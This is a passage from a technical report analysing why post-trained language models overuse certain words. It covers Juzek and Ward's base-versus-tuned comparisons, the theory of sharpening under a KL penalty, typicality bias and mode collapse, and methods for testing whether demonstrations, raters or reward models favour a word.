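### Juzek and Ward's two comparisons

In a 2024 study, Juzek and Ward ran the 10,000 human abstracts from PubMed and ChatGPT-3.5's rewrites of them through the base and Chat versions of Llama 2. For each model they computed what they call per-word entropy, which is higher when the text is less predictable to the model.

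| Text | Llama 2 base | Llama 2 Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Human abstracts | 1.616 | 1.051 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 rewrites | 1.633 | 0.886 |

The base model scored the two kinds of text almost equally, while Chat scored the rewrites clearly lower. Juzek and Ward concluded that fine-tuning and learning from human feedback might be important contributors to the overuse, but warned that something other than the overused words could explain the gap.

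That caveat is serious, because a rough calculation shows that most of the gap must come from text other than the 21 words in the study. The gap for Chat is 0.165 per word, averaged over the whole text. Suppose the 21 words made up 1% of the rewrites, several times what the four in the first table of this report would suggest. To produce the gap alone, each occurrence would have to account for a difference of 16.5, which in natural logarithms is a factor of about 15 million in probability. Swapping single words within otherwise identical abstracts would have isolated their effect.

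It is also unclear what the numbers measure. A Florida State University article about Juzek and Ward describes the measure as perplexity, but the formula in the paper multiplies each log-probability by the probability itself. Taken literally, that formula limits each token's contribution to about 0.53, so the average could not be 1.6. The figures could be average negative log-probabilities, or they could be the average entropy of the models' predictions, which is how widely each model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, regardless of which token follows. Entropy would explain why Chat scores lower even on human abstracts, since post-training often concentrates probability. Meng and colleagues, for example, found much lower entropy after SFT than in the base model. But if the figures are entropy, Chat's low score on the rewrites would show only that its predictions there were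 confident, not whether it gave ChatGPT's words a high probability.

In their 2025 study, Juzek and Ward measured word choice more directly. They collected continuations totalling about 2.3 million words from the base version of Llama 3.2 and 2.2 million from Instruct. They used GPT-4o to remove loops and chatty comments, grouped inflected forms together and compared how often each model used each word. Of 32 words that earlier papers had listed as overused by chat models, 28 were also on the list of words that Instruct used more than the base model. Cleaning the text with GPT-4o carries a small risk, since it might add words it tends to overuse, and a fixed set of rules would be safer.

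"Nuanced" tops the list, rising from 0.6 to 51.4 uses per million words, or 8,343%. The 0.6 appears to be a single use. The published base-model rates for the top words are all multiples of about 0.609, so 0.6, 1.2, 2.4, 4.3 and 6.1 correspond to 1, 2, 4, 7 and 10 uses. One use at 0.609 per million implies about 1.64 million words, fewer than the 2.3 million that Juzek and Ward give for the corpus. In 2.3 million words, one use would be 0.43 per million and two would be 0.87, neither of which rounds to 0.6. The same calculation gives about 1.77 million words for Instruct and 91 uses of "nuanced".

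If the base model used "nuanced" once and the post-trained model used it 91 times, the exact 95% interval for the increase runs from about 15-fold to about 3,400-fold. Juzek and Ward may have added one to every count to avoid dividing by zero, although they don't mention it. In that case the base model never used the word, and the interval starts at about 22-fold and has no upper limit. Either way, the increase is real, but its size is largely unknown.

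The ranking is therefore also unreliable. "Underscore" rose by 2,829%, about a third of the figure for "nuanced". But its counts of 7 and 221 give an interval from about 14-fold to just over 70-fold, so it may well have risen as much as "nuanced". Ranking by percentage also favours words with very low starting counts, and 14 of the 19 words in the published table have a base rate of 0.6. The base model would have to generate about 16 million words to use such a word ten times on average, which is a good reason to measure rare words at fixed positions instead.

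These intervals assume that uses are independent, but the uses of "radar" were not. Its rate rose from 0.6 to 16.4 per million, or about 29 uses in the Instruct text, which is unlikely to reflect a general preference for the word. Juzek and Ward found that several of the sampled abstracts were about radar, and that Instruct carried the word into its continuations while the base model did not. "Theanine", an amino acid found in tea, is probably on the list for the same reason.

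A simple check is to count how many different texts contain the word. An interval computed by resampling whole abstracts, rather than single words, would also be much wider for "radar". Juzek and Ward suggest that a larger corpus would help, and it would make any one topic matter less. But if Instruct stays on topic more reliably than the base model, it will repeat subject words more often in a corpus of any size.

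Other entries may reflect a change of register. "Firstly" rose from 2.4 to 119.2 per million and "secondly" from 6.1 to 103.4, which suggests that Instruct organises its text into numbered points. "Generalizability" is a word used to discuss a study's limitations, and Instruct may write about limitations more. The study did not measure each model's probability for the word in matching contexts, which would be needed to distinguish these cases from a changed preference.

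Comparing base and Instruct also cannot separate SFT from preference tuning, because Instruct has been through both. Juzek and Ward consider learning from human feedback the most plausible cause because none of the other differences, such as instruction tuning, safety training and work on tool use, are known to produce overused words. That is weak evidence, since few people had looked, and SFT examples written by other chat models are an obvious way to introduce such words. Their experiment with human raters adds separate support for the role of feedback. Even so, later citations state the claim more strongly. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* credits Juzek and Ward with concluding that preference tuning, rather than pretraining data, is the most likely origin of words like "delve". The Llama comparisons support only the broader claim that post-training contributes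 to the overuse.

*Not X, but When* compares the base and SFT versions of five model families, along with the DPO versions of two of them, Tülu and OLMo. The Mandarin phrase became more frequent at all seven steps, five from base to SFT and two from SFT to DPO.

### Comparing models token by token

Lin and colleagues' 2023 rank test checks, at every position in a text, how highly the base model ranks the chat model's token. A position is "unshifted" if the token is the base model's first choice, "marginal" if it is second or third, and "shifted" if it ranks lower. Across three pairs of models, only 5 to 7% of positions were shifted, with words like "However" and "Here" prominent among them. Two of the three tuned models, Vicuna and Mistral-Instruct, had SFT but no reinforcement learning from human feedback, yet much the same words shifted. SFT alone can evidently change an assistant's stock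 phrases, which is another reason not to assume that human feedback is responsible.

Token counts understate how many words change. Lin and colleagues found that "Rem", the start of "Remember", was often shifted. The rest of the word follows almost automatically from "Rem" and counts as unshifted, so one changed word yields one shifted token and at least one unshifted one.

The test also uses only text the chat model wrote. If a researcher selects places where the chat model wrote "delve", the base model will tend to seem less likely to use the word than it is on average, because the chat model's preference determined which places were selected. Scoring both models on human text as well, including places where the writer chose a synonym, corrects for this.

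Liu and colleagues measured which words gained the most probability under proxy-tuning. This method leaves a large base model unchanged and adjusts its output by the difference between the outputs of a small tuned model and its untuned version. On questions that invite common misconceptions, the words that gained most included "Here", "Additionally" and "While", with "Additionally" usually beginning the phrase "Additionally, it is important". They considered only tokens that occurred at least 100 times, which guards against the small-count problem. However, they ranked tokens by absolute change in probability, which favours common words, whereas percentage change favours rare ones. Direct training might also have changed different words than proxy-tuning did.

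Later studies have mostly applied such comparisons to reasoning and specialist knowledge. *Think Outside the Policy* (2025) reports a "shifted ratio" for models trained by reinforcement learning, which is the share of tokens outside the base model's top three. *ADEPT* (2025) uses the three categories on a model before and after continued pretraining, and the same approach could be used to check for words that arrived in midtraining. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) compares only the fine-tuned model's ten highest-scoring candidates for the first predicted token. That can show how an answer opens, but it would miss a preference for "delve" in the third sentence.

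Overlap in such studies is high partly because digits and symbols leave few plausible alternatives. In *Robust Reasoning via Dynamic Token Selection for Distribution-Aligned Self-Distillation* (2026), the base model's top-ranked token was among a reference model's top three at 99.17% of positions on the easiest mathematics problems and 97.78% on the hardest.

Meng and colleagues address the question more directly by looking only at positions where the models clearly disagree. They studied Qwen2.5-32B, an open base model from Alibaba, and two versions of it trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. Predictions hardly changed at over 98% of positions under SimpleRL, the more restrictive recipe, and at over 83% under DAPO, which has no penalty for departing from the reference model. Where predictions did change, the trained model's first choice was among the base model's top three more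 than 90% of the time with SimpleRL and more than 80% with DAPO. Only about 5% of DAPO's new first choices had a probability below 1% in the base model. SFT on the same base model changed predictions at far more positions.

The training in that study rewarded correct answers, not style, so the study gives no direct evidence about which words raters prefer, but it does suggest that reinforcement learning mostly promotes tokens that were already strong candidates. Fine-tuning on examples can promote tokens that the base model ranked much lower. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama 2 model on worked solutions that mark the final answer with four hash signs, then used it to adjust larger base models. More than 99.7% of the adjusted models' solutions used the hash signs, which the base models had been extremely unlikely to produce.

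## What pure sharpening predicts, and how to test for it

Even if a word was already a strong candidate in the base model, post-training may have raised its probability more than sharpening alone would. Testing this requires knowing how much sharpening alone would raise it. The standard theory of training with a reward predicts this amount exactly, but only for an idealised version of training.

### The optimum under a penalty

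Take a single prompt, and let *p*₀(*y*) be the probability that the reference model writes the whole response *y*. The developer wants a new distribution *q* with a high average reward *R* that stays close to *p*₀:

$$J(q) = \sum_y q(y)\,R(y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_0), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_0) = \sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{p_0(y)}$$

The second term contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. The strength of the penalty is β. The best distribution is

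$$q^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, p_0(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one. To check this, rewrite *p*₀ in terms of *q*\* and put it back into the objective, which then becomes

$$J(q) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, q^*)$$

*Z* does not depend on *q*, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when *q* equals *q*\*. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) credits the formula to the 2023 paper that introduced DPO. Dividing one response's probability by another's cancels *Z* and gives Li and Liu's equation for the log ratio.

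If all responses earn the same reward, the exponential factor cancels and the optimum is the reference model, so the penalty alone doesn't sharpen anything. Sharpening requires a higher reward for responses that are already likely under the reference model.

### Typicality bias

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that human raters create exactly this kind of reward. They cite psychological findings that people like what they have met before and take text that is easy to process to be truer and better. Raters should then prefer the more typical of two equally good answers. Zhang and colleagues use the base model's log-probability as a measure of how typical a response is, and write the reward as

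$$R(y) = R_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \log p_0(y)$$

where *R*<sub>true</sub> is how good the response really is and α is the strength of the bias. (They also include a noise term that depends only on the prompt, which cancels.) Substituting this reward into the optimum gives

$$q^*(y) \propto p_0(y)^{\gamma}\, e^{R_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Among responses of equal quality only the power of *p*₀ matters, and this is sharpening in its pure form. It resembles sampling at a temperature of 1/γ, except that it acts on whole responses instead of one token at a time. With γ = 3, four equally good responses change as follows:

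| Response | Reference model | Cubed | After sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.064 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.027 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.008 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.01 |

The responses stay in the same order, as they would for any γ above 1, so sharpening can't make a rare response the most likely one. In this example, only responses that start with a probability above about 0.32 gain, and the second most likely response is below that. As γ grows, nearly all the probability ends up on the most likely response, which is mode collapse.

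The derivation uses one model, *p*₀, in two roles. It is both the model that training must stay close to and the measure of what raters find typical. In most recipes the penalty refers to an SFT checkpoint, while Zhang and colleagues measured typicality with base models. The optimum for equally good responses is then

$$q^*(y) \propto p_{\text{SFT}}(y)\; p_{\text{base}}(y)^{\alpha/\beta}$$

The first factor fully preserves a preference for a word that SFT introduced, but typicality relative to the base model makes the word less likely if the base model gave it a low probability.

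### How strong the bias is

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on HelpSteer, a dataset that rates each response separately for correctness and helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. Within these pairs, the response with the higher average log-probability per token tended to have the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. Moving from one standard deviation below the average difference in typicality to one above it raised a response's chance of being rated more helpful by 17 to 19 percentage points. When they used all 28,283 pairs and controlled for correctness, they estimated α at 0.46 to 0.49.

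Even when two responses are equally correct, the likelier one may be better organised or longer, and raters may prefer it for that reason. This matters for explaining the raters' psychology but less for sharpening, because a reward that rises with likelihood has the same effect on the optimum whatever the raters' reasons.

Zhang and colleagues also tested five base models on four other preference datasets, using 2,500 pairs from each. The models gave the preferred response the higher likelihood 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. The researchers could not match these pairs on correctness, so some of the excess may arise because good answers are more predictable than bad ones. GPT-4 was the judge in one dataset, UltraFeedback, and its preference for likely text is not direct evidence about human taste.

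The abstract of *Verbalized Sampling* for the 2026 ICML conference calls typicality bias a "fundamental, pervasive data-level driver" of mode collapse. The bias does seem real, but its size is harder to judge, because Zhang and colleagues fitted α to the *average* log-probability per token while their derivation uses the *total* for the response. For a response of *L* tokens, the total is *L* times the average. If raters do respond to the average, the exponent for responses of equal length is

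$$\gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta L}$$

With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, this makes an enormous difference:

| Length of response | γ | What a 4 to 1 preference becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens | 3.85 | 208 to 1 |
| 20 tokens | 1.29 | 5.9 to 1 |
| 200 tokens | 1.03 | 4.2 to 1 |

Using the fitted α directly in the original formula would give γ = 6.7 at every length, and the preference would become more than 10,000 to 1.

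Even with the corrected exponent, typicality can change the overall style of a long answer. If two 200-token responses differ in average log-probability by 0.6 per token, they differ by 120 in total, and an exponent of just 1.03 favours the likelier one by an extra factor of about 30. But swapping a single word hardly changes the average, so the same bias would barely affect a choice between "delve" and "explore" in the middle of a long answer. If typicality makes "delve" more common in such answers, it probably does so by favouring a style of writing that contains the word.

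A very weak penalty would strengthen the effect. At β = 0.001, the exponent for 200 tokens is again 3.85. But a penalty that weak also amplifies every other difference in reward. A reward advantage of 0.01 for some unrelated quality multiplies the odds by *e*¹⁰, or about 22,000, so responses would almost never be close enough in quality for typicality to decide between them.

### Why words can change places

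Sharpening preserves the order of responses, but not necessarily the order of words. Suppose word A appears in four responses with a probability of 0.15 each, and word B in a single response with a probability of 0.40. The reference model produces A 60% of the time and B 40%. Sharpening with γ = 2 squares each response's probability, so the four responses contribute 4 × 0.15² = 0.09 and the single one 0.40² = 0.16. After normalising, B leads by 64% to 36%, although nothing in the training favoured it.

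The general formula for a word *w* in a context *c* shows what happened:

$$q^*(w \mid c) \propto p_0(w \mid c)^{\gamma} \times \sum_z p_0(z \mid c, w)^{\gamma}$$

The sum is over every possible continuation *z* of the response after the word, and it is largest when the continuation is predictable. This gives a word that opens a stock phrase, or belongs to a formulaic kind of answer, an advantage over one with many likely continuations. So a word's rank at one position in the base model is only a rough guide to the effect of sharpening.

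The same effect can make a rare word common. Suppose the word appears in only one response, which has a probability of 0.01, and 990 other responses have a probability of 0.001 each. At γ = 4, sharpening alone raises the probability of that one response to 0.91, making the word 91 times as frequent.

A push towards the word can do the same with little force. "Nuanced" was roughly 85 times as frequent in the Instruct version of Llama 3.2 as in the base version, by Juzek and Ward's uncertain estimate. For a rare word, the reward advantage that produces an 85-fold rise is

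$$\Delta R = \beta \ln 85 \approx 4.4\,\beta$$

This difference in reward is small under the usual model of preferences, where the log-odds that a rater picks one response over another equal the difference in their rewards. With β = 0.1, raters need to choose the version with the word only 61% of the time to produce the increase. With β = 0.01, 51% is enough. A very large increase is therefore not evidence that anyone strongly liked the word, and it favours neither sharpening nor a push.

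### Two tests

Sharpening acts on whole responses, so predicting its effect on a word requires whole responses. A researcher can sample many responses from the reference model at temperature 1 without top-p, then weight each one by *p*₀(*y*)<sup>γ−1</sup>. The exponent is γ−1 because the sampling already supplies one factor of *p*₀. The word's frequency in the weighted sample is the prediction for pure sharpening. If the chat model uses the word much more often than that, something else must have contributed.

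The researcher should estimate γ from the chat model's loss of diversity rather than from the word's frequency, since a freely chosen exponent can often reproduce a single frequency. One useful measure is the collision probability, the chance that two independent responses to the same prompt are identical, which equals the sum of the squared response probabilities. For the four responses in the first table of this section, sharpening with γ = 3 raises it from 0.30 to 0.49. Long responses in real text are almost never identical, so the researcher can use a measure of similarity for them instead. The γ that best reproduces the loss of diversity is then used to predict the word's frequency.

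Long responses are hard to compare because their total probabilities differ so much that one response in the sample may receive nearly all the weight. Longer responses are also less probable because they contain more tokens, so pure sharpening would favour very short answers. A chat model that writes longer answers than its base model has therefore undergone more than sharpening. Comparing short continuations of equal length, perhaps a sentence or two, reduces both problems.

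If the word never turns up in the sample, no weighting can make it appear. The alternative is to score pairs of texts that differ only in whether they use the word or a synonym. Combining sharpening and a push in the formula for the optimum gives

$$\log\frac{q(\text{word})}{q(\text{synonym})} = \gamma \log\frac{p_0(\text{word})}{p_0(\text{synonym})} + \delta$$

where δ is the reward advantage of the word divided by β. If the researcher plots the chat model's log ratios against the reference model's for many pairs, pure sharpening produces a line through the origin with a slope greater than 1. A push moves the whole line up. The difference is clearest in contexts where the reference model prefers the synonym:

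| Odds of word to synonym in the reference model | After sharpening with γ = 2 | After a 16-fold push |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 1 | 16 to 1 | 64 to 1 |
| 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 16 to 1 |
| 1 to 4 | 1 to 16 | 4 to 1 |

A test limited to contexts like the first row, where the reference model already prefers the word, would miss this difference because both causes would produce an increase there.

An upward shift in the line for "delve" against "look at" suggests a preference for "delve" itself only if it is larger than the shift for similar words. Training that favours formal prose in general would also move the line up for dozens of other formal words against their plainer synonyms. A real network that learns to prefer a word in one context also tends to prefer it somewhat in others, so a modest shift is weak evidence.

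The test that weights whole responses also picks up changes of style and topic, while the paired texts isolate the choice of word. If a word appears more often in free text than sharpening predicts but shows no shift in the pairs, the training probably favoured a kind of answer where the word is common.

### Could typicality favour a rare word?

The obvious objection to typicality as an explanation is that it should make models use common words, but the words they overuse are mostly rare in human text. A rater who likes familiar language should prefer "look at" to "delve into".

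Zhang and colleagues define typicality as the probability of a response given the prompt, so a word's overall frequency doesn't matter. A rare word can be likely in a particular context, and it can appear in a highly typical response, such as a formal summary that ends with an uplifting sentence.

This answer saves the explanation only if the base model assigns the word a high probability in the contexts where the chat model uses it, which seems doubtful for "nuanced". Suppose the base model's continuations of abstracts contained only as many places for the word as Instruct filled, about 51 per million words. If the word had a 10% probability in each place, the base model would have used it about five times per million words, but the actual rate was about 0.6. So either "nuanced" had a low probability even in those contexts, or the base model seldom wrote the kind of sentence that calls for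 it. Typicality could still explain the second possibility by favouring that kind of sentence, but it would no longer explain word choice.

Predictability for a model also differs from familiarity to a person. The word "underscores" may be predictable for a base model trained on millions of abstracts but sound stilted to a paid rater. The HelpSteer result connects the two only on average and for whole responses. Determining whether raters favour particular words requires experiments that vary the words.

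### Other routes to a few favourite answers

Mode collapse can happen without typicality bias. Suppose raters prefer one of two answers by 51% to 49%. Xiao and colleagues point out that a model trained to maximise the reward, with no penalty, would give the majority's answer every time.

With the KL penalty, the outcome also depends on the reference model. When β = 1, the odds after training are the odds in the reference model multiplied by the odds among raters. If both favour an answer by 70% to 30%, the trained model gives it 84% of the time, because the same preference is counted twice. This amounts to sharpening with γ = 2, and it happens without any psychological bias if raters choose between answers in the same proportions in which people write them.

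When the reference model already strongly favours one answer, raters' preferences change its output very little. If it favours one answer by 99 to 1 and raters prefer the other by 70 to 30, the answer raters like less still gets about 98% after training. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme version preference collapse, and show that it occurs even when the reward model represents raters perfectly. In experiments with Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, they found that the reference model usually gave one of two random responses nearly all of the pair's combined probability. They suspect that differences in length are responsible. If so, we can infer little from this finding about two synonyms in the same sentence, whose probabilities are usually much closer.

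GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, also attribute mode collapse to the objective itself. When the KL penalty is weak, small differences in reward become exponential differences in probability, so one kind of answer takes over. When rewards are exactly equal, as with two correct solutions to a mathematics problem, training should preserve the solutions' relative probabilities however weak the penalty is, so the rarer solution stays rarer. They propose raising the reward of good but unlikely responses until the optimum gives all good responses the same probability.

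Even when all correct solutions earn the same reward, training can make a word more common. Suppose 20% of a model's solutions are correct, and a word appears in 2% of the correct ones and 0.5% of the others, or 0.8% overall. Training that removes the incorrect solutions raises the word's frequency to 2%, while the correct solutions keep the same probabilities relative to one another. The word becomes more common because it is associated with correctness, even though the reward never depended on it, so paired texts would show no shift.

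By contrast, *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) claims that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. The disagreement is about how to define mode collapse. The paper proves that every response keeps a probability above zero, but one response could still have a probability of 99.9%.

Real training can also miss the optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a reward that only separates valid from invalid outputs. The ideal result would keep all valid outputs in their original proportions, but a network may be unable to represent that distribution exactly. If it can't and the penalty is weak, it does better by concentrating on a few outputs that are safely valid. Without any penalty, as in Olmo 3's recipe, there is no single optimum, because every mixture of the top-scoring responses earns the same average reward. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level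 Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that policies often collapse onto a narrow subset of equally rewarded outcomes. That subset may depend partly on which responses the model happened to sample early on, so the final order need not match the base model's.

DPO has its own way of departing from sharpening. Its loss depends only on how much the chosen response has gained relative to the rejected one:

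$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{q(y_{\text{chosen}})}{p_0(y_{\text{chosen}})} - \log\frac{q(y_{\text{rejected}})}{p_0(y_{\text{rejected}})}\right]\right)$$

where σ converts log-odds into a probability. Suppose both responses start at 10%, and training takes the chosen one to 8% and the rejected one to 1%. The loss improves, since the ratio has gone from 1 to 8, but 11 percentage points have moved to responses that nobody compared. A word found in neither response can become more common as a result. This would look like an introduced preference, even though no example or rater favoured it.

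### Collapse is common but not universal

The evidence from 2026 suggests that post-training does not always reduce diversity by the same amount. If it did, γ could be a constant, and all of this would matter less.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) provides evidence of collapse. The researchers asked GPT-4o for a uniformly random whole number from 1 to 100, and 78% of the answers were 42. When they ruled out 42, 52% of the answers were 37. They then compared base and instruction-tuned versions of three open models on five tasks that specified a distribution, such as 70% A and 30% B. They measured error by total variation, which is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for no overlap.

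| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

According to public descriptions, the Mistral model had only SFT, so collapse doesn't require human feedback. Further pretraining doesn't seem to cause it, since a version of Qwen2.5 with extra training on code had an error of 0.17. But the base models were also poor samplers, and Llama's tuned version had a lower error than its base on the 70/30 task (0.02 compared with 0.15).

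Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, found that instruction-tuned models can be either less varied or more varied than people. They computed the ratio of each of four models' collision probability to that of people, using a measure of similarity for computer programs. A ratio above 1 means the model repeats itself more than people do. On survey questions, three of the four models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On programming problems, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models wrote more varied programs than the human programmers. Fine-tuning on enough human answers moved the ratios towards 1 from both sides.

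SFT therefore pulls the model towards its examples, which doesn't necessarily sharpen it. The model becomes less varied if the examples are less varied, and a word's frequency should move towards its frequency in the examples, whether that means rising or falling. Skobelev and colleagues also cite earlier work in which reinforcement learning from human feedback reduced diversity for summaries but made no meaningful difference for general instructions, and they note that the stage with the largest loss of diversity differs between model families. The γ in a sharpening test should therefore come from the same model, stage and type of prompt as the word being tested.

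### What verbalized sampling shows

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy called verbalized sampling, which needs no training. The user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of asking for one joke. They argue that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to any prompt, and that the most typical response to a request for a distribution is a varied set of jokes.

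In a test on poems with a 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, the base model's diversity score was 45.4%. After DPO, asking for one poem at a time gave a score of 10.8%, or 23.8% of the base model's diversity, while verbalized sampling gave about 30%, or 66.8%. The tuned model could evidently still produce the alternatives, but they had become unlikely answers to the ordinary prompt.

It is less clear whether they are the same alternatives that the base model would have offered. The score measures how different the poems are in meaning, so two sets of poems can score equally even if they have nothing in common. The best evidence of a match comes from a request to name a US state. The probabilities that Claude 4 Sonnet stated had a KL divergence of 0.12 from the frequencies of state names in RedPajama, a large collection of web text. The divergence was 0.13 for GPT-4.1, compared with 0.44 for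 listing every state once.

RedPajama is a stand-in, however, because neither company has disclosed its training data. The frequency of "Texas" on the web also isn't the probability that a base model would answer "Texas" when asked for a state. Zhang and colleagues describe the comparison as a proof of concept on a simple task.

A model can evidently describe a distribution accurately even when its own answers don't follow it. Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o's descriptions of distributions had an error of 0.03 on tasks where its repeated answers had an average error of at least 0.43. Good stated probabilities for the 50 states may therefore reflect knowledge of which states people mention most, rather than a surviving tendency to answer in those proportions.

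Asking for probabilities may not be the important part of verbalized sampling. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with a plain request to generate all the answers. With up to 100 answers to simple questions, the plain request covered 92.8% of the possible answers for GPT-4o, and verbalized sampling covered 87.2%. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 93.8%. A model that writes a list has its earlier answers in context and can avoid repeating them, which would produce variety with or without stated probabilities.

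Recovering alternatives to an overused word doesn't reveal where the preference for it came from. A model that acquired "delve" from SFT examples could list "explore" and "examine" just as easily as one whose base model already favoured "delve". More varied answers can also share the same vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues print four poems about grief, two from the ordinary prompt and two from verbalized sampling. The verbalized sampling poems differ far more in their ideas, and one treats grief as a kind of warped physics, but all four poems include a chair.

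## Checking whether demonstrations, raters or reward models favour the word

If a chat model uses a word more than sharpening predicts, the next step is to check whether the training material favours the word. The Allen Institute publishes the example responses and preference pairs for Olmo 3, so anyone can search them. For closed models, outsiders have to imitate the process, for instance by paying people to compare texts.

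### Demonstrations

Demonstrations are the example responses that SFT trains a model to imitate. A model that imitated them perfectly, sampled at temperature 1, would use each word as often as they do in the same kind of text. Here are some invented rates for "delve" in essays, per million words:

| Base model | Demonstrations | After SFT | What imitation explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | 35 | all of the rise |
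| 5 | 40 | 120 | the rise to 40 at most |
| 5 | 3 | 30 | none of it, since imitation would lower the rate |

If the tuned model uses a word more often than the demonstrations do, imitation alone does not explain the difference. The first explanation to rule out is a sampling temperature below 1. Another is that a word that has appeared once in generated text often becomes more likely to appear again. Demonstrations that rarely contain "delve" may also teach a formal style that the base model already associated with the word.

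The demonstrations need to be of the same genre as the model outputs they are compared with. If essays make up a tenth of the demonstrations and the rest is code and mathematics that never contains "delve", a rate of 40 per million in the essays is only 4 per million overall. A tuned model that writes essays at 35 per million would then seem to have multiplied the rate almost ninefold. The count should also leave out the users' requests, because SFT usually doesn't train the model to produce them.

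Even a small share of demonstrations from another chatbot can pass on that chatbot's word preferences. If ChatGPT-3.5 wrote a tenth of a set of demonstration abstracts and scientists wrote the rest, the set would contain "delves" about 19 times per million words, nearly sixty times the rate in PubMed. It helps to count each source of demonstrations separately. A developer who finds such a source knows how the word got into the new model, but not why the older chatbot favoured it. Juzek and Ward listed sample dialogues among the possible causes in 2024, but they had no access to the dialogues used for ChatGPT.

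A researcher can also check whether a method of comparing models would detect a push from SFT at all. For *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, the researchers used SFT to make a small Gemma model favour ten words related to authority, then tested which measures could identify those words. The plain log ratio of the probabilities before and after, *p* and *q*, tends to pick out junk tokens that neither model would ever produce. The best measure they tried weights it by the average probability:

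$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p)$$

A token that goes from one in a billion to one in a million has a log ratio of 6.9 but scores only 0.0000035, while one that goes from 10% to 30% scores 0.22. However, this weighting can also hide large rises in rare words. Averaged over all positions, an 85-fold rise like that of "nuanced" in Llama 3.2 would score less than a fortieth of what a common word scores for going from 1% to 1.5%. The measure is more useful at positions where the rare word would fit.

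### Preference pairs

The simplest way to test whether preference data favours a word is to take the pairs in which exactly one response contains it and count how often that response won. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, did this for broader features in 2,500 pairs from Skywork, a public collection of preference data. A response won 54.4% of the time when it alone contained jargon and 65.5% of the time when it alone used a list format.

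A response with jargon may also be longer or more accurate, so these figures don't show what the raters were responding to. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore had a language model rewrite answers to add jargon while keeping the rest as constant as possible, and asked new raters to choose between the responses in each pair. Jargon was less strongly associated with winning in the rewritten pairs than in the original data. Part of the apparent preference may have come from other qualities of the responses, although the raters also differed.

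Without rewriting, a researcher can fit a model of the raters' choices:

$$\log\frac{P(A \text{ wins})}{P(B \text{ wins})} = b_1\,\Delta w + b_2\,\Delta \ell + b_3\,\Delta q + b_4\,\Delta \log p_0$$

Each Δ is the value for response *A* minus the value for response *B*. For each response, *w* is 1 if it contains the word and 0 otherwise, ℓ is the response's length, *q* is its quality and *p*₀ is its probability in the base model. If *b*₁ is clearly above zero, the raters favour responses with the word more than differences in length, quality and base-model probability explain.

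The comparison also needs to control for topic, because two responses to the same request may cover different subjects, and the word may fit only one of them. Controlling for quality is harder. A rater who likes "nuanced" may also give responses containing it higher quality ratings, and controlling for those ratings would then hide part of the preference. A rating of factual correctness, like the one in HelpSteer, is a safer control than a rating of overall helpfulness.

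Controlling for likelihood separates a preference for the word itself from typicality bias, the tendency to prefer likelier text. In an invented example, suppose that responses are equal in length and quality, and that raters choose the likelier response 60% of the time when neither response contains the word. Two words are each tested on 1,000 other pairs in which exactly one response contains the word. For both words, the response with the word wins 560 times.

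| Word | Wins when its response is the likelier one | Wins when its response is the less likely one | All wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| intricate | 480 of 800 (60%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 560 of 1,000 |
| pivotal | 330 of 500 (66%) | 230 of 500 (46%) | 560 of 1,000 |

Once likelihood is accounted for, no preference for "intricate" remains. Responses containing it win exactly as often as their likelihood predicts, and they come out ahead overall only because the word tends to appear in the likelier response. There is still a preference for "pivotal", since responses containing it win six percentage points more often than predicted in both columns. The word multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.3. Likelihood alone would give "pivotal" 500 wins, and 60 more would rarely occur by chance.

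### Reward models

To test a reward model, a researcher can score a response, swap one word for a synonym, and score it again. The difference between the two scores is the word's reward advantage over its synonym in that context. The researcher should replace the word with the synonym in some texts and the synonym with the word in others, because the original wording usually fits its sentence best.

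Each reward model has its own scale. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) scored one-word answers with ten public reward models, and the variance of the scores ranged from less than 0.001 to about 12, so a gap of 0.2 could be very large for one model and negligible for another. Swapping a few hundred pairs of ordinary synonyms and comparing the scores shows how large a difference is normal for a given model.

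The same swaps can separate a push from sharpening. The researcher plots each score difference against the base model's log ratio for the two texts and fits a line:
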